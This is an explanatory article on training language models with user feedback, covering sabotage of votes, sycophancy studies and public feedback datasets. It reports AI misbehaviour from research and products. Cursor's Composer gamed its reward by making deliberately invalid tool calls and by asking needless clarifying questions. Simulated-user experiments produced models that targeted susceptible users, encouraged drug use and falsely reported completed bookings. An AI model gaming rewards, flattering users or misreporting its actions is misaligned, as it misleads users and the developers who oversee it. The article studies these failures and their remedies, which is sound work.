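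Questions with known answers are a more direct check. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete responses or other unusual behavior. Such checks catch people who click without reading, but a saboteur can pass them by reading carefully and lie only about the subject they want to influence.

Removing outliers works best when false votes are few and look unusual. If saboteurs outnumber honest voters on an obscure question, the honest votes are the outliers. On common questions, the outliers may be people with minority views or, as in Huang and colleagues' data, people who have voted only a few times. A developer could instead limit how much any one account can affect a single topic, which reduces a saboteur's influence without requiring the developer to judge whether their votes are sincere.

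Openness lets outsiders look for problems the platform has missed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, notes that the site publishes its ranking code, a log of changes to its methods and some of its votes. Auditors can recalculate rankings from the released votes, but they can't check the votes the site keeps private. Someone planning to manipulate the rankings can study the same code and data.

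## Does training on what users approve of serve them?

Even if every vote is honest and careful, training on votes produces a model that is better at winning votes. That helps users only as long as they approve of the answers that are good for them. It can fail through reward hacking, where a model raises its score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose, or through sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sycophancy is harder to correct because a flattering answer may be what the user meant to reward. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each described what happened when they trained a widely used product on its users' reactions.

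### Meta's Love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do so for about 0.1% of responses. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these hearts into a reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

They first checked whether hearts were linked to users returning. Among new users, a rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference in the rate of thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs down the odds were 7% lower.

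They then trained a classifier on a million responses to predict which would get a heart. To test it, they had ten versions of the chatbot's model answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts it had produced in live tests. A developer could therefore use such a classifier to screen new models before release. But nobody had trained those ten models to score well on the classifier. The classifier was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

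Next, the team trained Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters on three rewards. Two came from annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety, and the third was the predicted chance that a user would give the response a heart. They made three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
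| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on a test set | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to about 1,100 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% interval for the moderate version's increase is 0.7% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, though one person can send many. The aggressive version's increase is much more certain.

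Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages don't mean much, because a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero. The differences in score are easier to interpret. A drop of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer roughly 56% of the time, and a drop of 0.07 implies about 52%.

The most visible change was that responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though they were no longer than before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The aggressive version also started ending conversations for no reason. In one exchange, the user typed gibberish several times, and each time the model said goodbye and wished them well. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

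The cause was in the training data, where responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, but the model could say goodbye whether or not the conversation had gone well. Although the live rate of hearts still rose in the order the classifier predicted, a heart had become weaker evidence that the model had helped anyone. The team had chosen hearts partly because they were linked to people coming back, but they don't report whether the people who got these goodbyes did come back.

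### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It reports no experiment isolating the thumbs reward, so its account supports calling that reward a probable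 contributor, but not the sole cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI said more bluntly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI approved the update because the offline tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. User approval was therefore both a reward in training and a reason to release the model. If users tend to reward flattery, a trial that measures whether they like the model will not reveal sycophancy.

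### Cursor's coding model

Cursor makes a code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes training the model on what programmers do after it responds, such as whether they keep its edit or send a dissatisfied follow-up. These are implicit signals rather than labels, because nobody has marked the answer good or bad. They also cover people who would never click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. But a kept edit, like an unedited answer, may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed.

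Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so nearly all the data is on-policy. In live tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error.

It does describe two reward hacks. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a tool call in a set format. The developers had been discarding any example with an invalid call. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at some task. A real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a deliberately invalid call scores 0 because the example is discarded. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

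In the other hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are often appropriate, so the habit was hard to recognise as a fault in any single conversation. The developers noticed it because they were tracking how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward.

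Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because real users are trying to get something done. That seems plausible for code, since users can see whether it runs, but someone who asks whether they were right in an argument with their sister has no similar way to check the answer.

### Do people's choices reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, searched the Anthropic dialogues for the source of sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then used these features to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more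 than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthful responses.

They also wrote responses to 266 common misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between a helpful correction and a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake. The workers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the answer that agreed with the mistake higher 45% of the time. The answers that agreed with mistakes were unusually persuasive because each was the best of 4,096 attempts.

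When the researchers used that reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes, a form of sycophancy, less often, but the language model repeated them more often during reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

The most recent check, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the pull towards agreement is weaker than people often assume. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so the study used a language model to grade both how far each response in three datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

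| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Same | Chosen response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right, but the datasets diverged when the user was wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable response won more often than it lost by 23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 points in the Anthropic dialogues. In Community Alignment, it lost more often than it won, by 2.3 points.

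That should worry anyone planning a public platform, because Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they share any mistakes in the prompt. They haven't tested this conjecture. The contrast between the datasets fits it, but the datasets also differ in their models, prompts and instructions.

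### How a slight preference grows in training

A weak preference for agreement can still have a large effect on the model. Shapira and colleagues work this out for the standard goal of high reward with a KL penalty. Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let m_agree be the average of e^{r/β} over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m_correct the same average over its corrections. Under the best policy,

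$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

Suppose a user writes, "Water boils at 100 °C in Denver, right?" The reference model agrees 30% of the time, and 52.5% of voters prefer the answer that agrees. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that answer's reward is only 0.1 higher. With beta at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e¹ = 2.72, so the trained model agrees 54% of the time. With beta at 0.05, it agrees 76% of the time. If 52.5% of voters had instead preferred the correction, agreement would fall to 14% with beta at 0.1.

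Optimizing for a reward model's score can make sycophancy more or less common, depending on which answers the model gives higher scores on each prompt. The researchers took questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common, while on the rest it made sycophancy rarer.

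### When people approve of answers that may harm them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested how agreeable answers affect the people who read them. The study first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people did. They also sided with the poster in 51% of Reddit disputes where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

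The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some participants imagined themselves in one of those disputes and read a single reply. Another 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that affirmed or challenged what they had done. In all three experiments, people rated the affirming answers about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model more and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

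In the live conversations, people who talked to the affirming model felt 25% more in the right about their dispute and were 10% less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the answer came from an AI changed these judgements.

The experiments have some limits as evidence of harm. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The researchers compared affirming answers only with disapproving ones, because readers often took neutral answers as mild support. They also measured what participants intended to do straight after the conversation, not what they later did. The results do show that ratings taken at that point favor the affirming answer, including in the imagined disputes, where outside judges had sided against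 the user.

Thumbs ratings from real users show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. A classifier flagged those that could distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

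The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. Approval was still above average in conversations where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted or made judgements that didn't fit their values, and they often expressed regret in these conversations. Users may therefore rate an answer lower once they have discovered the harm, but ratings given before then would miss it. The researchers couldn't tell from this data how the same people would have rated a different answer, and each rating covered a whole conversation.

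### Models that learn whom to manipulate

When a few users reward harmful answers, everyone else's votes may not outweigh theirs. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used KTO to repeatedly train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users.

In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. In another, a chatbot tried to book a flight, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use and reported bookings it hadn't made. The users rewarded what looked good to them, so this can happen without anyone trying to sabotage the model.

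The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave everyone else sensible advice. Training on approval rewards this targeting. Suppose good advice wins approval from 90% of ordinary users and 10% of susceptible ones, and the rates are reversed for harmful advice. Giving everyone good advice earns 88.4% approval, while giving each group the advice it prefers earns 90%. The model can learn from the extra 1.6 points, but a developer watching the overall approval rate would see only a slight improvement.

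Language models played all the users, and the descriptions of the susceptible ones hinted at gullibility. According to Williams and colleagues, the result doesn't depend on those particular hints. Nobody has shown this kind of targeting in a product trained on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of the conditions for it do exist in products, since a chatbot with memory has background information about each user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models, with no further training.

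### Why developers still want users' judgement

Paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and they may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. This is Han and colleagues' main argument for training on hearts. It also complicates their results, because the helpfulness score came from a model of annotators' choices. Some of the drop in that score may reflect warmth that users wanted in a casual chat and annotators didn't value, but saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello is still a poor reply.

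Annotators have this problem too. The crowd workers in the Anthropic dialogues chose the more agreeable response about as often as Arena's visitors did. The main advantage of annotators over users is that the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can't learn to exploit one person's weakness.

Users also find faults that tests miss. OpenAI partly blames thumbs data for the GPT-4o episode, but says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This suggests that a thumbs-down is a good reason to review an answer, but that training a model to maximize thumbs-ups is risky. Someone still has to do the review, because users also mark down honest bad news. In the simulated booking task, truthful reports of an error tended to get negative feedback.

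### Remedies that researchers have tested

Meta combined approval with other rewards and limited its weight. The moderate version kept most of its helpfulness and didn't start repeating goodbyes, though it still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so nothing directly penalised an unhelpful goodbye on the prompts used for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they haven't tried it.

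Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\Big\}$$

In the Denver example the penalty is 0.1, which cancels the agreeing answer's lead and returns agreement to 30%. They prove that the penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible. They haven't trained a model with it, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To use it, a developer needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and a policy can learn to fool the detector with hints and selective emphasis.

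Another option is to collect ratings later. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), simulated shoppers asked a chatbot about three products and then decided what to buy. Buying a product that lacked the feature they needed scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. When the chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero. The chatbot told one shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did.

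The team then let the shoppers find out what they had bought before they rated the chatbot. Satisfaction and the value of the purchases rose, and the model's reply now included the fact that no television met the requirement. The method worked with PPO and DPO, and Liang and colleagues report that it also did better in a study with human participants. During training, a language model simulated the outcomes, which is easier to do for a purchase than for advice about a marriage.

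A public platform could ask people a few days later whether an answer had worked. Only some would reply, and the delay would make it harder to tell which answer had mattered. Return visits would be a poor substitute, because Cheng and colleagues found that people also intend to return to a model that flatters them. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same problem if the company measures satisfaction by continued use.

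Adding AI supervision has had mixed results. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the bad behavior, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training set. AI judges can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small model with judges told to emphasize or play down each one. Emphasizing the values, rather than playing them down, raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points.

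After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. The choice of test matters, because the models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't change at all. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behavior. A developer would do better to test the model on the kinds of conversation it trained on, and to give it the same question from users with different backgrounds. The test should also include users who are right, since a model that contradicts everyone would otherwise get a perfect score.

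Someone also has to be willing to act on a bad result. In April 2025, OpenAI failed to block a release over the model's behavior when live trials looked good. It later committed to blocking future releases in such cases.

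## What have public feedback projects collected, and what should a platform record?

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor use their users' reactions inside the company, so researchers elsewhere depend on feedback that public projects collect and release.

### Volunteers who wrote both sides

OpenAssistant, run by the non-profit LAION, asked volunteers to write prompts and the answers an AI assistant should give. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project split the work into short tasks. A volunteer could write a first prompt, reply as the user, reply as the assistant, rate a message, or rank several replies to the same message. Because the tasks were short, the project could keep whatever volunteers had finished before they left. More than 13,500 people contributed, and the first release had 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 ratings.

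So many people wanted to write prompts that the organisers held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the release, 52,159 consist of a single prompt. Replying as the assistant earned more points on the project's leaderboards because it often required research, and replies that other volunteers ranked highly earned extra points. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89% were men and the median age was 26. A few very active contributors supplied a large part of the data.

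Fine-tuning on the best-ranked conversations raised a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model's average score on a set of language tests from 72.3 to 74.0. A 12-billion-parameter Pythia model stayed at 60.3 after similar training. Reinforcement learning helped less consistently than in OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It raised a Llama model's average from 68.0 to 68.5 but lowered its score on a coding test from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect the results were less consistent partly because their reward models learned from rankings of human-written answers but then had to score model-written ones.

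Yannic Kilcher, the founder of OpenAssistant, announced in October 2023 that the project was closing. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the team could no longer justify the work of running the servers and moderating contributions. LAION published a final dataset, oasst2, which is still on Hugging Face.

### Votes between unnamed models

Arena needs much less from each contributor, only a question and a vote. It first released 33,000 conversations with votes in 2023. A later release by Arena (2025) has about 140,000 votes from April to July of that year, with the full text of each conversation. Slightly more than half of these conversations were in English. Voters could choose either answer, a tie or "both bad", so the data distinguish two equally good answers from two bad ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the data for studying model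 performance, loses some of this detail because it gives a "both bad" vote the same score as a loss.

On Arena's newer site, people can keep asking questions after they vote. Two new models then respond, and both receive the winning answer as part of the conversation. About 30% of the votes in the 2025 release came after the first vote in a conversation. Google's Gemini models won less often in these later votes, but the drop was smaller when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. Anyone who trains on these conversations therefore needs to know which model wrote each answer, not only the last two.

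Arena has also released 230,000 conversations about images, which *VisionArena* used to fine-tune models. More recently, Arena published the full history of its leaderboards, which contains models' scores but not the votes or conversations behind them. Most of the votes it has made public come without text, so they can't be used for DPO, which needs the prompt and both answers. When Singh, Nan and colleagues gathered Arena's data for a 2025 study, they found about 1.9 million votes without prompts and 100,000 with them.

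The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, because English dominates the existing data. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that by February 2026 it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, about 89% of them in French. Visitors don't need an account, and they can vote on a whole conversation or react to a single answer. The team publishes both kinds of feedback continuously. It is hard to say how much training this has led to, because only 25 of the people who had asked for the data answered a survey. Of those, 32% had used it to train models.

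### Who benefits from Arena's votes

Companies whose models appear on Arena can learn from its data, but some receive far more of it than others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. A developer's share depends on how often the site picks its models, how long those models stay on the site and how many versions the developer enters. In the month before the release of Llama 4, Meta was testing 27 versions privately and could compare their results before choosing which to release.

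To estimate the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with increasing shares of it. As the share rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions like those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena disputed much of this. It said that its policy, published in March 2024, lets any developer test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it shows the best models more often to give visitors better answers. It also said picking the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points to a model's score after 3,000 votes, and less as new votes arrive. On the Elo scale, an 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of the time.

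Arena also accused the researchers of undercounting open models, and put their share at 40.9%. The gap comes mostly from definitions. Singh and colleagues counted 41 fully open-source models separately and estimated their share at 8.9%. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena's objection to the training experiment is stronger. An AI judge scored the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment shows that Arena data help a model with similar questions, but not how far the model would climb in a ranking by human votes.

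In an early response, Arena said it publishes a score only for the version a company releases. Willison pointed out that this doesn't answer the main complaint, because the company can choose that version after seeing how all its versions scored. Arena later promised to list the models it retires and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score, but under the policy in its FAQ, a version that a company never releases doesn't get a public score.

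### Donated chats and paid specialists

ShareLM lets people donate conversations they were having anyway. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a Chrome extension that records chats on two common types of website for trying out open models. Users can give a thumbs up or down to each answer or to the whole conversation. The extension keeps chats on the user's computer for 24 hours before uploading them, and the user can delete any of them during that time.

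The ShareLM collection has over 2.3 million conversations, but nearly all come from older datasets that the team converted to a common format, including a million ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. ExtScope, which tracks browser extensions, listed 35 users of the ShareLM extension in June 2026. The software isn't obviously the reason for the low number, since ten testers rated the installation 4.8 out of 5. At the time of the paper, however, the extension didn't work with the closed models that most people use.

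Paying people gives the collector much more control over who judges answers and how. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA had more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compare answers. Judging science questions required a relevant degree, and judging code required experience as a software engineer. As in HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people judged each pair, said how strong their preference was and explained it in writing. They could search the web but not use AI tools.

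NVIDIA released the resulting 40,476 comparisons under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that permits any use with credit. Reward models trained on them scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a model recognises the better answer. The best earlier reward models had scored about ten points lower. Arena has collected many more judgements from the public, but no experiment has compared what a model learns from equal numbers of Arena judgements and NVIDIA comparisons.

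Wang and colleagues used prompts written by the public, which they took from WildChat and from ShareGPT, an older browser extension for sharing ChatGPT conversations.

### Why open projects are hard to sustain

In *The Future of Open Human Feedback* (2024), researchers from several fields looked to open-source software and citizen science for ways to keep such projects going. They propose building specialised models around communities of users, who would give feedback because it improves a model they rely on. The feedback would also go into a common pool that anyone could train on. Cursor already uses its users' reactions to improve its coding model, but without a common pool.

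The existing projects provide some evidence that people contribute when they get something in return. Arena and compar:IA offer free access to many models, and compar:IA has had over 300,000 visitors without offering points or payment. ShareLM asks people to donate data and offers nothing immediate in exchange. However, compar:IA's government backing and its place in a national digital skills course may also have drawn visitors. A platform that pays for written reasons or corrections may collect a chatbot's instead of a person's, since *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025) notes that people on data collection platforms now use language models to finish their tasks faster.

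Feedback projects also have to cover the cost of generating the answers people judge. OpenAssistant relied on donated computing power. compar:IA began with free credits from companies including Google and Microsoft, then switched to paying for its own use so that it could plan its costs. Arena earns income by selling evaluations to AI developers, but this makes the companies it ranks its customers. Large developers can buy feedback. Arena's 2023 release cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, and none of that data was public.

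### One record for the Denver question

Suppose a visitor asks about Denver and sees answer A on the left and answer B on the right. They mark A as fail and B as good, choose B, change "100" to "95" in A, and explain why. The table shows what the platform should store; the model names are invented.

| Field | Value in the Denver record | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | "At what temperature does water boil in Denver?"; no earlier messages, files or user profile | Every loss that uses the probability of an answer given its prompt; the check for corrections that the prompt doesn't support |
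| Exact model version for each answer | A: Model M, version 4.1; B: Model N, version 2.0 | Selecting on-policy data; ranking models |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1; limit of 500 tokens | Measuring how often a model makes a mistake; finding answers that the limit cut short |
| Both answers | "In Denver, water boils at 100 °C."; "About 95 °C, because air pressure is lower at Denver's altitude." | DPO, IPO and reward models trained on pairs |
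| Order on screen | A left, B right | Correcting for position bias |
| Mark on each answer | A fail; B good | KTO, BCO and good/fail classifiers |
| Choice and strength | B, much better (tie and "both bad" were also available) | DPO, for the choice; DPO with an offset, for the strength; half votes, for ties |
| Corrected text | A becomes "In Denver, water boils at 95 °C." | Supervised fine-tuning on edits; models of editing cost |
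| Reason | "That's the sea-level figure." | Training on hindsight; separating errors from personal wishes |
| Contributor | Random code | Estimating reliability and strictness; limiting one person's influence |
| Language | English | Comparing quality across languages; finding answers in the wrong language |
| Time | 5 December 2026, 14:10 UTC | Detecting bursts of false votes; testing on feedback newer than the training data |
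| How the platform asked | Visitor volunteered; form version 3 | Correcting for silent users; comparing results from different forms |
| Consent | Version 2 of the consent text; publication and training allowed | Leaving out records whose contributors didn't agree to a particular use |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 for the visitor's text; each developer's terms for its answer | Selecting text that a developer may train on |

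The sampling settings matter because they change how often each answer appears. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a temperature of 1, the model in the running example writes "100" three times as often as "95". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares that ratio, so the model writes "100" nine times as often. A developer comparing two versions of a model could mistake a change in temperature for a change in the model's knowledge.

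Platforms can just as easily forget to record which version of the feedback form they used. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one supplier most often called an answer "better", while those from another tended towards the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the suppliers had trained people differently or the second group had easier prompts. A platform that redesigns its form could have the same problem, and without the version number it couldn't separate the old data from the new.

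The software should leave a field empty if the visitor didn't fill it in. If the visitor chooses B but doesn't mark either answer, the software shouldn't infer the marks from that choice. It should also record whether a visitor skipped a question or never saw it. Keeping all the feedback in one record helps a developer avoid counting one person's opinion several times.

None of the projects covers everything in the table. The main fields in Arena's 2025 release include ties and "both bad" votes, but not the strength of a preference, a reason or a correction. HelpSteer3-Preference includes preference strength and reasons, but its annotators didn't rewrite answers for it. compar:IA stores only a short-term code for each session, so nobody can track a visitor's reliability over several months. To compare groups of users, as PRISM and Community Alignment do, a platform would also need to ask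 about their backgrounds, which makes users easier to identify. ShareLM asks for age, country and gender but lets users leave them out.

### What contributors agree to

Arena and Public AI, a free chat service run by the non-profit Metagov, ask for different permissions. Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users own what they write but give the company a permanent, irrevocable licence. Arena and the model developers may use the conversations to improve their products. Public AI adds a chat to the public dataset only if the user chooses to share it. It shows the user exactly what it will publish and lets them choose a licence, whether to appear under a name, and whether others may train AI on the chat.

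Asking permission for each chat gives people more control, but it also means more clicks and probably fewer records. Public AI's default setting asks others not to train generative AI on a chat unless they give credit. This request is machine-readable, but it can't stop anyone from training. *Flywheels and Bargaining Power*, from the same project, argues that permissions attached to each item could eventually let contributors set a price for their data or withhold it. A platform whose main purpose is training should ask directly for permission to train, separately from permission to publish.

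The contributor's permission covers only part of the record, because the answers come from a model whose developer may restrict their use. compar:IA releases its data under France's open government licence but doesn't allow training on answers from proprietary models or some open-weight ones. Of its 104 models, 29 are proprietary. If the site picked every pair equally often, only 52% of votes would compare two non-proprietary models, and the restrictions on open-weight models would make the share usable for training even smaller.

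These limits may also apply to corrections. Changing "100" to "95" leaves most of the model's sentence in place, so the edited text probably falls under the same terms as the original. Those terms don't cover the visitor's prompt, so a developer can give it to a model with more permissive ones. Wang and colleagues did this for HelpSteer3-Preference. They removed ChatGPT's earlier answers from the donated conversations, had other models write replacements, and signed a contract with the French developer Mistral to release answers from two of its models. Ratings can also be restricted. The team notes that OpenAI's terms can limit some commercial uses of datasets labelled by GPT-4.

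### Personal data and deletion

People put personal details into prompts even when a site tells them not to. compar:IA uses a language model to find conversations with such details and drops them along with their votes, which removes about 5% of conversations. Conversations about health or family are probably dropped more often, since people are more likely to mention personal details in them. ShareLM's software instead removes names, addresses and phone numbers and keeps the rest, though its developers warn that no shared text is fully anonymous.

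Removing details can also damage the record as training data. If the software replaced "Denver" with "[place]" in the prompt and both answers, the prompt would no longer support the correction from 100 to 95. Termignon and colleagues mention this kind of distortion as one reason they drop whole conversations. A platform that masks details should check whether each correction still makes sense.

Deletion is easiest before anything leaves the contributor's computer, as with ShareLM's 24-hour delay. Once a dataset is public, the platform can remove a record from its own copy but not from other people's. Metagov's *Terms and Privacy* (2025) tells contributors this and makes their consent the legal basis for publishing their chats. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Arena generally relies on its "legitimate interests" to use personal data for research, and on consent where the law requires it.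 The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, recognises both bases. Arena's policy tells European users that they may ask for deletion, object to uses based on legitimate interests, and withdraw any consent.

To honor such a request, a platform has to find the right records. Arena warns that it may be unable to verify the identity of someone who has no account. ShareLM gives each user a random code, which they can copy from the extension and send in to have their conversations removed. Because the code is stable, a developer can also use it to estimate the user's reliability without a name or email address. Public AI computes its pseudonyms from account identifiers without adding a secret value, so anyone who obtained the identifiers and knew the method could match each pseudonym to an account. A random code avoids this, but a person's chats, read together, can still identify them.

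Deleting a record doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it. The parameters mix the influence of every record, so a developer can't simply subtract one record's influence. The reliable way to remove it is to retrain without the record, starting from a copy of the model that never used it. Retraining for every request would be far too expensive, but a platform that regularly trains from the same starting model can leave out withdrawn records each time. To do so, it has to keep a list of which records went into each version. It also has to tell contributors, before they agree, that versions already in use won't change.

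Age is also a problem for platforms that want the whole public to take part. Arena and Metagov require users to be at least 18. But compar:IA is popular in schools, and its team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through the national digital skills course, so some of the people ticking its consent box are likely to be children. A platform with child users needs to agree with schools on who can consent for them before it publishes what they write.
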